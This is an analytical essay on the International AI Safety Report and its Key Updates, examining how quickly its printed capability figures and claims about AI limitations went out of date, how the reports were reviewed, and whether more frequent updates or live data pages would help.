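The chart makes progress look somewhat faster than it was because it places o3 at its announcement date and every other model at its release date. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025. The caption notes this, and also that some of the newer models had better supporting software and used more compute per question. Better models therefore account for only part of the jump in scores.

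Bengio noted that there was no public information on how o3 performed in real-world use, especially on open-ended tasks, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. He still concluded that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate", mainly because inference scaling might overcome some earlier limitations. Inference scaling makes models more expensive to use, but he cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

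This conclusion has a different status from the rest of the 2025 Report. The main text lists slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possibilities without choosing between them, whereas the note leans towards the faster two. The 2025 Report's disclaimer says the document does not represent the Chair's views, but the note clearly does, since Bengio writes part of it in the first person. He was entitled to add it, because the rules the UK government published in 2024 give the Chair the final say on content. Under those rules, the Expert Advisory Panel is also entitled to see a near-final version. The 2025 Report does not indicate whether the Panel saw the note, and there was little time for a proper review over the New Year.

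A policymaker who quotes the note should therefore attribute it to Bengio, not to the 96 experts. Epoch AI's later evidence of acceleration supports his judgement so far. But in January 2025, a single company's early results were weak evidence for it, so the cautious wording was appropriate.

The 2026 Report has no such note, although METR revised its time horizons five days before publication.

### What Key Updates add and how they differ from a full edition

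A note at the front can cover a few weeks of news, but not the months that follow. The original plan was for two publications in 2024, in the second and fourth quarters. The second publication slipped to January 2025, and the next full edition took another year. Key Updates brought the pace closer to the original plan.

Bengio and his two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, gave a further reason for the updates in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025), published the same day as the first update. They argue that people get used to new capabilities so quickly that they lose their sense of how fast AI is improving. Reasoning models, for example, were new and poorly understood in January 2025, but by October millions of people used them daily without finding them remarkable. A dated record of what systems could do a few months earlier helps to correct people's sense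 of the pace.

The First Key Update had 18 writers and the Second had 13, compared with 33 for the 2026 Report. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both Updates, and both list 23 Senior Advisers. The main difference from the Report is in outside review. The 2026 Report names about 70 individuals and 48 civil society and industry organisations as reviewers. The First Key Update thanks five people for comments, the Second thanks three, and neither lists reviewing organisations.

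The acknowledgements may understate the amount of review. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' web page about the publication, *First key update* (2025), reports that four Australian organisations contributed, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy. If AI companies had no part in the review, that would remove one possible source of influence, but it would also exclude the people most likely to notice an error about their own models.

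The Updates use the same kinds of sources as a full edition, including company documents marked with an asterisk. About half of the 94 references in the First Key Update's capabilities chapter are preprints. The 2024 rules allow sources without peer review because the field moves so fast, and a short report on the past nine months would be hard to write without them. The Second Key Update cites a preprint from around the start of the month in which the Update was published.

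The First Key Update contains most of the trend evidence. Its sources include METR for time horizons, Epoch AI for software engineering scores and training run sizes, and the data company Scale AI for scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which has over 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects.

The Second Key Update is mainly about safeguards and risk management, but it includes a few trends. One is that prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards, has become slightly less successful over time, though attackers who get ten attempts still succeed about half the time. Another is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, "now" lag less than a year behind the best closed models. The Update made this claim in November 2025, citing a 2024 report by Epoch AI and the 2025 AI Index, whose first-named author, Nestor Maslej, also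 helped write the Update. The claim may well have been correct, but most of the evidence for it was considerably older than "now" suggests.

### How quickly the printed figures aged

*International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the best score on Humanity's Last Exam as about 26% in August 2025. Fifteen months later, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The comparison is not exact, because the Update does not specify whether models could use tools, which usually raise scores. Even so, a reader who relied on the Update's figure in late 2026 would badly underestimate how well AI systems can do on this test.

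The starting point is also unclear. The Update says that models released in early 2024 scored below 5%, while the article that Bengio and his lead writers published the same day puts the leading score at about 5% "at the beginning of this year", meaning 2025. Both could be roughly right if few better models had taken the test by early 2025. But the rise to about 25% would have taken around a year and a half by the Update's dates and about eight months by the article's.

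The Chair's note charts o3's FrontierMath score of about 25%, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. In their October article, Bengio and colleagues write that the leading score rose from about 10% at the beginning of 2025 to about 25%. A reader who compares the two 25% figures could conclude that scores did not rise for most of 2025. Bengio and colleagues presumably counted only released models, which would exclude OpenAI's early result. This is reasonable, because the released o3 scored much lower in Epoch AI's own test, but they do not explain why they omitted the earlier figure.

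A benchmark can also lose its value, as SWE-bench Verified did. The First Key Update uses Epoch AI's data to chart a rise in the best score from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. The text beside the chart warns that models may have seen the test problems during training, which is called contamination. In one analysis, up to 35% of the text that models produced matched the benchmark's problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026, four months after the Update, that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

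The 2026 Report came out that same month with SWE-bench Verified in its main chart of benchmark scores. It warns about contamination in general, which gave readers some protection, but a newer score could not have fixed that part of the chart. The First Key Update's warning remained valid for longer than the number it qualified.

Humanity's Last Exam has a milder version of this problem. According to the title of an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The First Key Update cites the analysis only to support a general remark that evaluations have shortcomings, not beside the 26% score. If many of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system would score well below 100%, and small differences between high scores mean little.

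Statements about what AI cannot do are the most outdated. A table in the 2026 Report lists tasks that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI cannot perform, including solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. In a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, "Quantifying the mathocalypse", djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so a lucky search for an exception cannot explain most of them. The table does not define novel insight, so it is debatable whether these results required it, but few policymakers would have expected them after reading that entry.

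The same table includes independently carrying out multi-day projects. METR's progress report for March to June 2026 made this entry outdated, at least for software projects where progress is easy to check.

The 2026 Report's list of key developments says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, a figure that was already old when the edition appeared. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in October 2025, before the Report's cut-off ("ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman", Tech.eu, October 2025). OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) puts its total at 1.2 billion. "At least 700 million" is still true, and the introduction to the same edition says "almost a billion", but the lower figure is in the list that busy readers are most likely to see.

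### More frequent updates

The obvious remedy is to publish more often. If it takes two months to turn evidence into a publication, the evidence in a yearly report is between two and 14 months old when someone reads it. The maximum falls to eight months for a half-yearly report and five for a quarterly one. The difference is large for software tasks, because the length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks 11 times as long as the printed figure after 14 months, four times as long after eight, and 2.4 times as long after five.

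The main drawback of quarterly reports is the extra work for reviewers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Expert Advisory Panel had three publications to comment on. Nominees with other jobs may read each draft less carefully if there are four a year, and countries with few AI specialists would probably find it hardest to keep up. Quarterly reports could also encourage the writers to cover whatever was in the news.

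The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that the UN panel's working groups save time by releasing half-yearly and special reports as preliminary drafts, then finalising them after consulting a wider expert committee. Governments would get evidence sooner, but journalists and officials would quote the draft, and a later correction might reach few of them. At least one outside specialist should check any trend figures before the draft goes out, because a wrong date or success rate can change the message.

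It is also unclear whether the Key Updates will continue. AAP's press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes that Update as "a bridge" to the 2026 edition. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio says the aim is to "continually provide" decision-makers with timely updates before that edition. No further Update seems to have followed in 2026, although the case for publishing one was at least as strong as in 2025.

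### Live data pages and statements that last

The 2026 Report acknowledges that reviews of AI capabilities, including itself, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field", and that no single, continuously updated synthesis exists. Forecasting groups already update their pages between editions of the Report, so linking to those pages would help to fill this gap with little effort. Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified is a good example. The First Key Update cites a page with that title, and readers who look it up now can learn about OpenAI's verdict, which a chart printed in 2025 cannot show.

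However, a live page can change after reviewers have approved the text that relies on it. For example, METR was right to correct its time horizons in March 2026, but the Report's reviewers had no say in the correction. If the Report always displayed the latest figures, Epoch AI and METR, which have their own funders, would in effect be writing part of it without the Panel's comments. They could alter a trend by choosing which models or tasks to add, without any decision by the Chair.

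Live pages also make it harder to check old claims. The First Key Update states that the four largest training runs so far all produced models published in 2025. It cites Epoch AI's database for this, with the year 2024 and no access date. The database has changed since then, so a reader can't be sure which version the claim is based on. Linking to an archived copy as well as the live page would solve this.

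Careful wording needs no extra review and gives outside groups no control over the text. The First Key Update gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam "as of August 2025", which remains accurate however far scores rise. The 2026 Report could have dated its list of limitations in the same way and named the test or observation behind each one, so that readers would know what to look up later. But readers would still not have the new number, and writers who want a sentence to last may be tempted to make it as vague as the range from slow to extremely rapid progress.

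It would be sensible to date each figure in the reviewed text, provide an archived source and a link to the live page, and publish a Key Update whenever new evidence changes a conclusion and not just a score. The Chair's note is still a good way to cover news from the last weeks before publication, and it would be better if two or three Senior Advisers with different views could each add a sentence.
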